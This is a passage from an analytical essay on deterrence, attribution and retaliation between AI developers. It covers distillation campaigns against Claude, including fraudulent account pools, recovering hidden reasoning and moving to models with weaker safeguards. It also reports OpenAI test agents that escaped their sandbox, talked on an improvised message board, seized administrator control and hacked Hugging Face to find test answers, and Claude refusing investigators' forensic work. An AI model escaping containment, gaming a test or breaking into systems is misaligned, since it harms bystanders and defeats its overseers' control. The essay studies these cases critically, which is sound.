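On an average day in that fortnight in July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many queries as Anthropic had attributed to it in the entire February report. Alibaba alone sent more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at recognizing distillers, so growth may have been smaller than the table suggests. Still, these figures suggest that public exposure did not deter the companies.

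The companies also changed their methods. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million queries a day. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returned a coded reference to its full reasoning with each answer, so they saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

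Other developers obtained the material indirectly. SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded while passing other people's questions to Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect customers' conversations. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anyone writing a rule against probing would have to decide whether it covers queries like these, which real customers wrote for their own reasons.

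Zhipu's behaviour is the most informative because it shows that a defence at one developer can send the distiller to another. Its researchers wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. The safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

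### The September advisory and China's warning

The US government had already threatened sanctions over distillation earlier in 2026. In early September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a detailed joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government likely knew. They said the copying had been going on since at least late 2024, nearly two years before the advisory, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

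Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, or may have got the dates wrong. They also count gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't clear the companies, but an accused company could use them to contest the advisory.

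The agencies announced no penalty in the advisory. They recommended that American companies look harder for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Anthropic had announced something similar in June, when it launched Fable 5. According to the statement Willison quotes, the company would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Such covert measures can hurt an offender, but they are a poor deterrent, because an offender that doesn't know it is being punished has no reason to change its behaviour.

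China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The spokesperson offered talks, but complained that the United States had frequently threatened sanctions over distillation that year, and warned that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The simple version of the repeated game leaves out this kind of threat to retaliate against a response, which gives the victim more to lose by responding and so makes a response less likely.

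Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the Trump administration had already held off on restricting exports to these firms to avoid friction with Beijing. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which American companies may not export without a licence.

### Penalties with other stated grounds

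Washington did act against Chinese AI companies that autumn, but mostly over other matters. In October it ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) describes the sanctions case as one of alleged intellectual property theft. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry condemned both moves and promised "all necessary measures" to defend Chinese firms, but did not specify any.

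A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Days later, the department put Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, on the Entity List. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

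These measures may well hurt more than any penalty for distillation would have. But they give a Chinese developer little reason to stop copying American models, because it would lose its access to chips even if it stopped.

### What blocking achieved, and what threats did not

Blocking had a much clearer effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

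According to 许, customers who opened an API account after 31 August can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had been doing to extract hidden reasoning. A two-stage filter detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in connection with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

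By late November there were signs that this was slowing the companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a new flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

No company is known to have given up distillation because of a threatened penalty. The timing alone cannot rule out that American threats caused some of the fall, since Washington had made them repeatedly that year and the advisory came within weeks of the new safeguards. But Anthropic measured how much reasoning the distillers obtained, which drops when a filter works even if they try as hard as ever, whereas a deterrent would reduce the number of attempts. Zhipu also retreated from Fable because its attempts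 failed, not because it feared a penalty, since it went straight on to easier targets.

The remaining 1–10% may still be worth having. As a rough comparison, a tenth of Alibaba's exchanges from May to July would be about 15 million, close to the combined total for the three companies in the February report. Anthropic's research found that distillers can gain a lot from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

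Blocking also costs the victim money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic said publicly that it had given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments companies use to measure usage. It acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier, and warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies built defences too. This may weaken the assumption that victims will respond, since a seller with weaker finances might prefer the income, particularly if it expects its competitors to keep selling to the same distillers.

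The dispute is the nearest thing to a live test of detection and response between AI developers, but the two sides had no agreement to enforce. Anthropic's terms of service are a seller's rules for its customers, not a mutual promise. The United States and China had promised each other in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, but they had no such understanding about distillation. Anthropic had also refused to serve Chinese companies from the start, so it had no cooperation to withdraw when it caught them. The case is therefore good evidence that a seller can detect and obstruct mass copying, but weak evidence about whether Chinese developers would keep a promise that gave them something in return, such as lawful access to American models.

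### Is distillation theft?

China's Commerce Ministry disputes that the Chinese companies did anything wrong, saying both that the accusations are groundless and that the practice is normal. The second defence would matter even if all of Anthropic's figures were right. The ministry's spokesperson pointed out that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models in large numbers, and accused Washington of a double standard. The technique is the same, but the makers of those Chinese models published them for others to use, while Anthropic forbids such use of Claude.

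In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) argues that distillation is closer to learning than to piracy. Karim, who teaches at Monash University's business school in Malaysia, compares the distiller to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes notes and later teaches a condensed course. The distiller copies no files, code or weights. Copyright offers the model's seller little help. American courts require a human author, so a model's answers probably have no copyright to infringe, and copyright has never protected ideas or methods.

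The comparison works well for learning from answers but less well for how these companies gained access. A student who kept attending under hundreds of false names, paying with stolen cards after the university had banned them, would be in trouble whatever the notes were for. That supports a promise about how companies gain access to a rival's model. China would find it much harder to accept a promise that treated all learning from a rival's outputs as theft, and American developers might find it awkward too.

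The central question in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is how much the copying contributes. If distillation adds little, a developer would give up little by promising to stop, and the promise would hardly be worth enforcing. The US agencies think it adds a great deal, while Xinhua quotes the Commerce Ministry as crediting China's progress to long-term basic research and sustained investment. Both have an interest in the answer, as does Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them.

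Anthropic's comparison of two student models shows that full reasoning is better training material than summaries, but not how the students would have scored with neither. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters to at least one developer, though the evidence is a single anonymous source who called it only part of the cause. On 23 November the same company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.4. The Business Times reports that Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and credits a new design with making it as good as models three or four times the size. If so, Z.ai can make progress through its own engineering while American companies are blocking it, although it may also have found a teacher with weaker safeguards.

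## Working out who was responsible

Anthropic used the accounts through which companies were copying Claude to identify those companies. Someone who breaks into a network doesn't open an account or pay a bill, so the victim of theft or sabotage usually has less evidence of who was responsible.

Attribution means working out who carried out an act and who is responsible for it. Investigators can often trace an attack to particular machines, but these may belong to another victim of the attacker. Investigators still have to find out which organisation ran the attack. Even then, it may be unclear whether that organisation's leaders ordered it or whether its government is responsible.

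A victim can correctly identify the machines used in an attack and still blame the wrong people. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020).

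### When a government answers for a company

The usual starting point in international law is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army or intelligence services. It is responsible for a company's acts when the company is using governmental powers given to it by the state's law. It is also responsible for the acts of private parties who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control, and for private acts that it later adopts as its own.

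Courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but would have been responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control, for organized armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility. Under the stricter test, a government would not be responsible for an AI company's break-in merely because it funds the company or buys its models.

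A state may still be at fault for failing to prevent harm from its territory. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 concerned mines in Albanian waters that had badly damaged two British warships. The court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Under this duty, the state is responsible for its own inaction, not for the private act. Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace, although they endorsed a version of it as a voluntary norm in 2015.

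In the distillation dispute, the American agencies judged in September that the Chinese government likely knew about the copying. That knowledge is relevant to the government's duty to prevent harm, but it does not show that the government controlled the companies. The United States would also have to show that the copying violated its rights as a state.

Parties to an agreement could avoid arguments over who was responsible by deciding in advance that each government answers for the developers on its territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out. A government that accepted such a rule for AI would probably want to supervise its companies much more closely.

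### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them in time. The company cut off the intruder's network access on 13 July.

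Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system but named no operator. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one whose weights anyone could download. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer, though not a particular one.

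The intruder had worked from someone else's machine, which was running on Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power. Early reports therefore counted Modal among the victims, but Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password, and the intruder had used it as a base. If Hugging Face had retaliated against the machine's owner, it would have harmed a bystander.

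The culprit was OpenAI, which did not know it. The company had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described three earlier occasions when its staff had seen signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, a team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
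- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

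On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source of the attack.

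This evidence was convincing because each company had recorded the same secrets independently. But they found the match only because OpenAI called, and a rival that had broken in deliberately would not have called. Hugging Face might have identified the source without the call, since it had recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine they used as a base. However, a server name in a log is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker can plant a false name or hijack the server.

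The investigation also depended on other developers' AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face could run that model on its own computers, so no evidence left the company. A victim that can use only a rival's online service might have to send its evidence to a suspect.

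### What a rule of response would have required

The two companies had made no promises to each other. The agents took no model weights and did not sabotage any training, so even the three promises would not clearly have covered the attack. Suppose that both companies had promised not to break into each other's systems, and that each would respond to a breach it detected.

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What the rule would have prescribed |
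|---|---|---|
| **13 July** | Someone was in its systems | Stop the intrusion; there is nobody to penalize |
| **16 July** | The intruder was an AI agent, perhaps from a leading developer | Ask the other parties to check their own systems |
| **20 July** | Its stolen credentials were in OpenAI's files | Demand that OpenAI stop the agents and explain |
| **21 July** | OpenAI had admitted the attack and called it unintended | A penalty, if unintended acts count as breaches |
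| **26 August** | OpenAI had seen warnings since May | A stronger case for a penalty, on grounds of carelessness |

A rule that required a response as soon as the victim detected a breach would have failed on 13 July, when there was no one to respond to. It would have been more dangerous on 16 July, because if Hugging Face had accused OpenAI then, OpenAI would probably have denied it in good faith, and would have seen any penalty as an unprovoked attack. In Axelrod's game, players know their own moves, but a developer running thousands of agents may not know everything they have done. An honest denial is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be.

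Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The worst part would have been the week between 13 and 20 July, when American officials would have detected a sophisticated intruder and suspected who was responsible but had no proof. The Chinese developer might have known as little as OpenAI did.

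### Whether an accident should count as a breach

Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and one of its engineers said publicly that the agents issued destructive commands to its cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result. Still, the agents did not get in by accident, since they searched for credentials and used them for days.

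Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he intended to cause the damage. That reasoning is hard to apply to OpenAI because the choice to enter was made by its agents rather than by a person.

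The best reason to count acts that an AI agent commits without orders as breaches is that any state could otherwise pass off a deliberate act as an accident. A state could order an agent to steal a rival's weights and, if the rival noticed, call it a test that went wrong. The logs that might disprove this would be on the state's own machines. The victim also loses as much whether or not the theft was ordered.

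However, a penalty cannot deter something that nobody decided to do, though it can make developers more careful. It can also discourage them from owning up. OpenAI named itself a day after it found the match, although Hugging Face had not publicly accused anyone. A company that expected full retaliation would have been tempted to keep quiet. Anthropic and Meta both reported within weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*), so such cases are unlikely to be rare. If each one ended cooperation, developers would soon not be cooperating at all.

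A sensible compromise would be to treat an unintended intrusion as a breach but make the penalty depend on the operator's conduct. An operator that stops its agents, tells the victim, deletes what they took and pays for the damage would face no further penalty. It would lose this protection if it hid the incident, used the stolen material or had ignored clear warnings. By this standard, OpenAI would do well for its conduct after 20 July and much worse for its conduct before, especially its decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The compromise works less well for stolen weights, because the victim has no good way to check that every copy has been deleted.

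### Olympic Destroyer and the forged clues

An attacker can also try to get someone else blamed, which security researchers call a false flag. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and wireless network. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and this attack used North Korean internet addresses. The software also contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

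Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed in March 2018 that this record was a forgery. It described programming tools from the 1990s, but the software contained code that only much newer tools would have produced. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus malware. American officials had already told the Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

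The forgers had copied a clue that analysts were likely to check, but got a detail wrong that few would have looked at. Investigators corrected the mistaken attribution by comparing several kinds of evidence, which is slow. The criminal charges came 32 months after the attack, which is four times as long as the estimated American lead in AI. The officials reached their first private judgement in about two weeks, but the public could not examine the intelligence behind it.

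Imitating another group's hacking methods is getting easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five state-linked hacking groups in simulated networks. They argue that the imitations were close enough to mislead analysts who identify attackers by technique alone.

### How better detection can weaken deterrence

An attacker that expects to be identified only half the time expects half the penalty. Baliga and colleagues show that the effect is more complicated when there are several suspects. In their model, any of several attackers may strike a defender, who sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one. The defender may see an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong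 attacker.

The attackers affect each other even though none of them cares what the others do. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk of retaliation and attack more too. Baliga and colleagues give the Olympic attack as an example, since North Korea's record made it less risky for Russia to strike. An AI developer that watches only its main Chinese rival could give other states the same opportunity.

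An example with invented numbers shows how better alarms can backfire. Suppose developer A has two suspects, B and C, who each attempt ten thefts a year. A's alarms catch half of B's attempts and a tenth of C's, but do not show who was responsible. B sets off five alarms a year and C sets off one, so there is an 83% chance that B caused any given alarm. If punishing the wrong party harms A four times as much as punishing the right one helps it, A should act only when it is more than 80% sure, so it punishes B.

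A then buys better alarms, which catch half of C's attempts as well. A now detects ten thefts a year instead of six, but each is as likely to be C's as B's, so A can no longer justify punishing either. B could make 40 attempts a year before A could again be 80% sure that a detected theft was B's.

Waiting for proof can have a similar effect. Suppose that after every theft, A's investigators are 85% sure B did it, so A punishes B every time. A new technique then proves B's guilt in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the lack of proof lowers the investigators' confidence to 75%, which is below A's threshold for punishing B. A now punishes B for fewer than half its thefts, even though A's investigators know more than before.

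In the model, deterrence always improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, detects more attacks while identifying attackers just as well, or misses attacks it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Deterrence also improves if the defender commits to a policy in advance, as long as the policy does not call for more retaliation after every signal. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three authors, recommends strong retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. An agreement between AI developers could include such a policy and state how confident a party must be before it responds.

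### When it is better not to blame anyone

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod, 2017) models the decision to accuse as a game in which one side decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to blame it. The victim's best choice depends on how much it knows, what each outcome is worth, what each side believes about the other, and whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame. Under some conditions, the victim should tolerate the attack. The paper also examines how an accident or a mischievous third party could undermine peace. The Hugging Face and Olympics cases fit those descriptions well.

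The culprit's vulnerability to blame matters because even an accurate accusation can fail. Suppose a victim is 90% sure who the culprit is but thinks there is only a 50% chance that blame would hurt the culprit. The accusation then has a 45% chance of working. If a failed accusation would hurt the victim as much as a successful one would help, the victim is better off saying nothing. Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 did not stop the distillers, which suggests that this is a real concern.

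Failing to respond also does harm, because each unanswered theft gives other thieves reason to expect no response. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a campaign that investigators called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attackers.

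### Convincing others without revealing how you know

A victim that is sure who attacked it may still need to persuade others. Without evidence, allies may not join in a penalty, and onlookers may mistake the response for an unprovoked attack. But the best evidence often comes from a spy or from access to the attacker's own network, and publishing it would end that access. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack in December 2014, it withheld some of its evidence to protect sources, and many independent security experts were unconvinced. The New York Times reported a month later that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years.

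The parties can get around this by showing the evidence to a reviewer they both trust. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the three earlier warnings, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI was careless. Parties to an agreement would do better to settle a reviewer's scope before an incident gives any of them something to hide.

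A victim can also look for other evidence that supports the same conclusion and that it can safely publish. American officials could discuss the forged record in Olympic Destroyer freely once Kaspersky had found it in a public sample. But the victim needs to prepare the published case as carefully as the secret one, as the muddled dates in the American advisory on distillation showed.

Anyone could repeat the test on Pangu and Qwen, but the owner of a secret model that has been stolen cannot allow that without revealing the weights. It could instead let a trusted examiner compare its weights with the suspect model's in private. The owner could also publish a cryptographic hash of its weights when it finishes training. A hash is a short code calculated from the files, which reveals nothing useful about them but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The examiner could then confirm that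 the owner had those exact weights before the suspect model appeared and did not fabricate them afterwards.

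## What the wronged party can do in return

A company that knows who attacked it can refuse to deal with the attacker, accuse it publicly, sue it or ask a government for help. A state in the same position can also, within limits, break its own legal obligations to the attacker.

### What a company can do by itself

The quickest response is to cut off the offender's access. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code to test their upcoming model, GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

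Anthropic needed nobody's permission, acted at once and could have restored access just as quickly. But the penalty was mild, since OpenAI released GPT-5 nine days later. It was also a confusing signal, because earlier that year Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. If a supplier withdraws access for ordinary competitive reasons as well as for breaches, its rivals have less reason to think good behaviour will protect them. An agreement could fix this by guaranteeing each party some access, which the others could suspend only after a breach.

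A developer can also stop sharing safety information, such as warnings about new ways around a model's safeguards. This would hurt the offender but also expose its customers to attacks that a warning could have prevented. It makes more sense to withhold joint research or early access to new models first.

Publishing the evidence takes little effort, and it matters most to an offender whose customers have to trust it with their data. Publicity didn't stop the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, and a mistaken accusation can lead to a libel suit.

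An American company can sue over stolen weights under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and a court can order the thief to stop using the weights and pay damages. Suits against foreign companies are possible but slow. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, in 2017 because engineers who left Motorola for Hytera had taken thousands of confidential files. A jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020. The judge later reduced the award, and an appeals court was still dealing with the case in 2024, by which time a stolen AI model would have been obsolete for years.

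Finally, the victim can ask its government to prosecute the offender, impose sanctions or restrict its access to chips. These penalties can be far heavier than anything a company could impose, but officials weigh them against other interests. The Trump administration, for example, held off on export restrictions to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Why a company should not hack back

In the United States, a company that broke into a rival's server to delete its own stolen weights would generally be committing a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to other people's computers and makes no exception for victims of theft. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to create a limited exception, but neither passed. A company also cannot rely on the right to take countermeasures under international law, because that right belongs to states.

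There are good reasons for the ban. The server may belong to a bystander, like the Modal customer whose machine OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face. Deleting one copy achieves nothing if the thief has another. And the offender's government may not believe that the wronged company acted alone, which would turn a commercial dispute into an international one.

A company has much more freedom on its own network. It can shut out suspicious accounts, plant decoy files and record everything an intruder does. It can then give the results to a government with the legal authority to go further.

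### How antitrust law limits joint punishment

A penalty from one company is often weak because the offender can go to a competitor, as Zhipu did when Claude Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its copying. American developers might therefore want to agree to all cut off anyone who steals from one of them, but such an agreement could break the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

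If AI companies jointly refused to serve a company that had distilled their models, its lawyers would probably cite a 1941 Supreme Court ruling on a similar boycott. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court ruled against the guild and said the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying had been unlawful too.

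*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the antitrust problem with a joint pause in development. Each company may decide on its own to pause, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. But if the companies make commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and set consequences for defection, those arrangements are evidence of an agreement. An agreement not to steal should be easier to defend than a pause, because it doesn't reduce anyone's output, but jointly penalizing a violator would still be legally risky. A safety justification may not help either, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public.

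Companies have more room to share warnings. Felstead describes an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for exchanging information about cyber threats and defences. It would let a victim tell other developers how a thief got in, and each could then decide separately what to do. The exemption does not cover a joint penalty. Companies that want one could ask the Justice Department to review their plan in advance, although that would not stop a private lawsuit. Legislation would be a better solution. Felstead points out that obeying a statute that required developers to pause would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the same should be true of a statute that required them to cut off a thief.

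### What a state may do without breaking the law

States can respond in many ways that are unfriendly but lawful, which international lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission (2001) lists examples such as limiting diplomatic relations, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. A state can also protest, expel diplomats or refuse visas. Most export controls on chips count as retorsion too, unless the state has promised in a trade agreement not to impose them.

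A state that uses retorsion does not have to prove who attacked it, or even that anyone broke the law. This is very useful in AI disputes, because states have never agreed that spying is unlawful in itself. If an intelligence service copies a rival country's model weights, it may not violate international law unless the two countries have a treaty against it. A non-binding joint declaration would not change that, so a victim that relied on one would have only retorsion.

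If the agreement were a binding treaty, the wronged party could also suspend it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this when the other party commits a material breach, which roughly means violating something essential to the treaty's purpose. A victim of theft could then stop keeping its own promises until the two sides settled the matter, which is the closest thing in international law to tit for tat.

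### Countermeasures and their conditions

A countermeasure is an act by a wronged state that would normally violate its obligations to the offender, but that the law excuses because the offender violated the law first. In 1978, for example, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States ordered Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles, although an agreement between the two countries allowed them. The two governments agreed to arbitrate before the order took effect. The arbitrators found that France had breached the agreement and that the American response met the requirements for a countermeasure.

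Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contain the conditions. The table applies them to a case in which state B has violated a treaty by stealing weights from state A.

| Article | Condition | Effect on A's response |
|---|---|---|
| **49: purpose and limits** | A may act only against the responsible state, to make it comply, and as reversibly as possible | A may suspend an obligation until B deletes the weights and pays compensation |
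| **50: protected obligations** | A may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or breach diplomatic immunity | A may not bomb B's data centre |
| **51: proportionality** | The response must be commensurate with the injury | A has to estimate what the theft cost it |
| **52: notice** | A must first demand that B comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate; urgent measures may come before the announcement and offer | B gets a chance to give in, but also time to prepare |
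| **53: termination** | A must stop once B has complied | B has a reason to comply |
| **54: other states** | The article leaves open how far states that B did not injure may join in | A's allies are safer using retorsion |

The first condition matters a great deal for theft because a countermeasure is supposed to bring the offender back into compliance, not punish it, and copying a set of files takes only hours or days, so the breach may be over before A can respond. But if the treaty also forbids keeping or using a stolen copy, B remains in breach for as long as it has the weights, and A can demand that B delete them. Even if the treaty covers only the copying, A may still use countermeasures to obtain compensation.

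The wronged party does not have to respond in kind. The International Law Commission rejected such a requirement, partly because the wronged party may not be able to do to the offender what the offender did to it. The Commission adds that a response involving the same or a closely related obligation is more likely to be proportionate. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require the wronged party to consider the injury, the gravity of the offence and the rights involved. After Hungary breached a treaty by abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

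Governments disagree about how many of these conditions bind them. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the United States has argued that the conditions other than necessity and proportionality are "far from clear". Giving notice is especially awkward before a cyber operation, because the target may learn from it which weakness to repair. The governments of AI developers could avoid this dispute by writing their own rules into a treaty, since the Articles apply only where states have not agreed otherwise.

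### Punishing the wrong party

A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the words of the International Law Commission. If it blames the wrong state, even by honest mistake, it has no legal excuse for breaking its own obligations and may owe compensation. Chatham House notes suggestions that good faith might reduce the state's responsibility, but says that the original breach must have actually occurred and that the state must attribute it before responding, even when an attack is moving quickly.

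The same danger exists if the state has found the right hackers but cannot connect them to a government. Suppose a Chinese company steals weights from an American one without instructions from Beijing. China may be at fault for failing to prevent the theft, but it did not commit it. If the United States suspended an obligation to China on the ground that China had stolen the weights, the United States would be in the wrong.

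This gives states a good reason to begin with retorsion. A state that mistakenly embargoes an innocent country makes an enemy and loses some trade, but it has probably not broken the law. The innocent country may not care much whether the embargo was legal, however, and may retaliate anyway.

### Whether the victim would still want to respond

A threat deters only if the offender believes that the victim will carry it out. Suppose that B would gain 10 by stealing A's weights and A would lose 10. A threatens trade restrictions that would make B lose 15 and A lose 3. If B believes the threat, it won't steal the weights. But once B has stolen them, A has already lost 10 and would lose another 3 by carrying out the threat.

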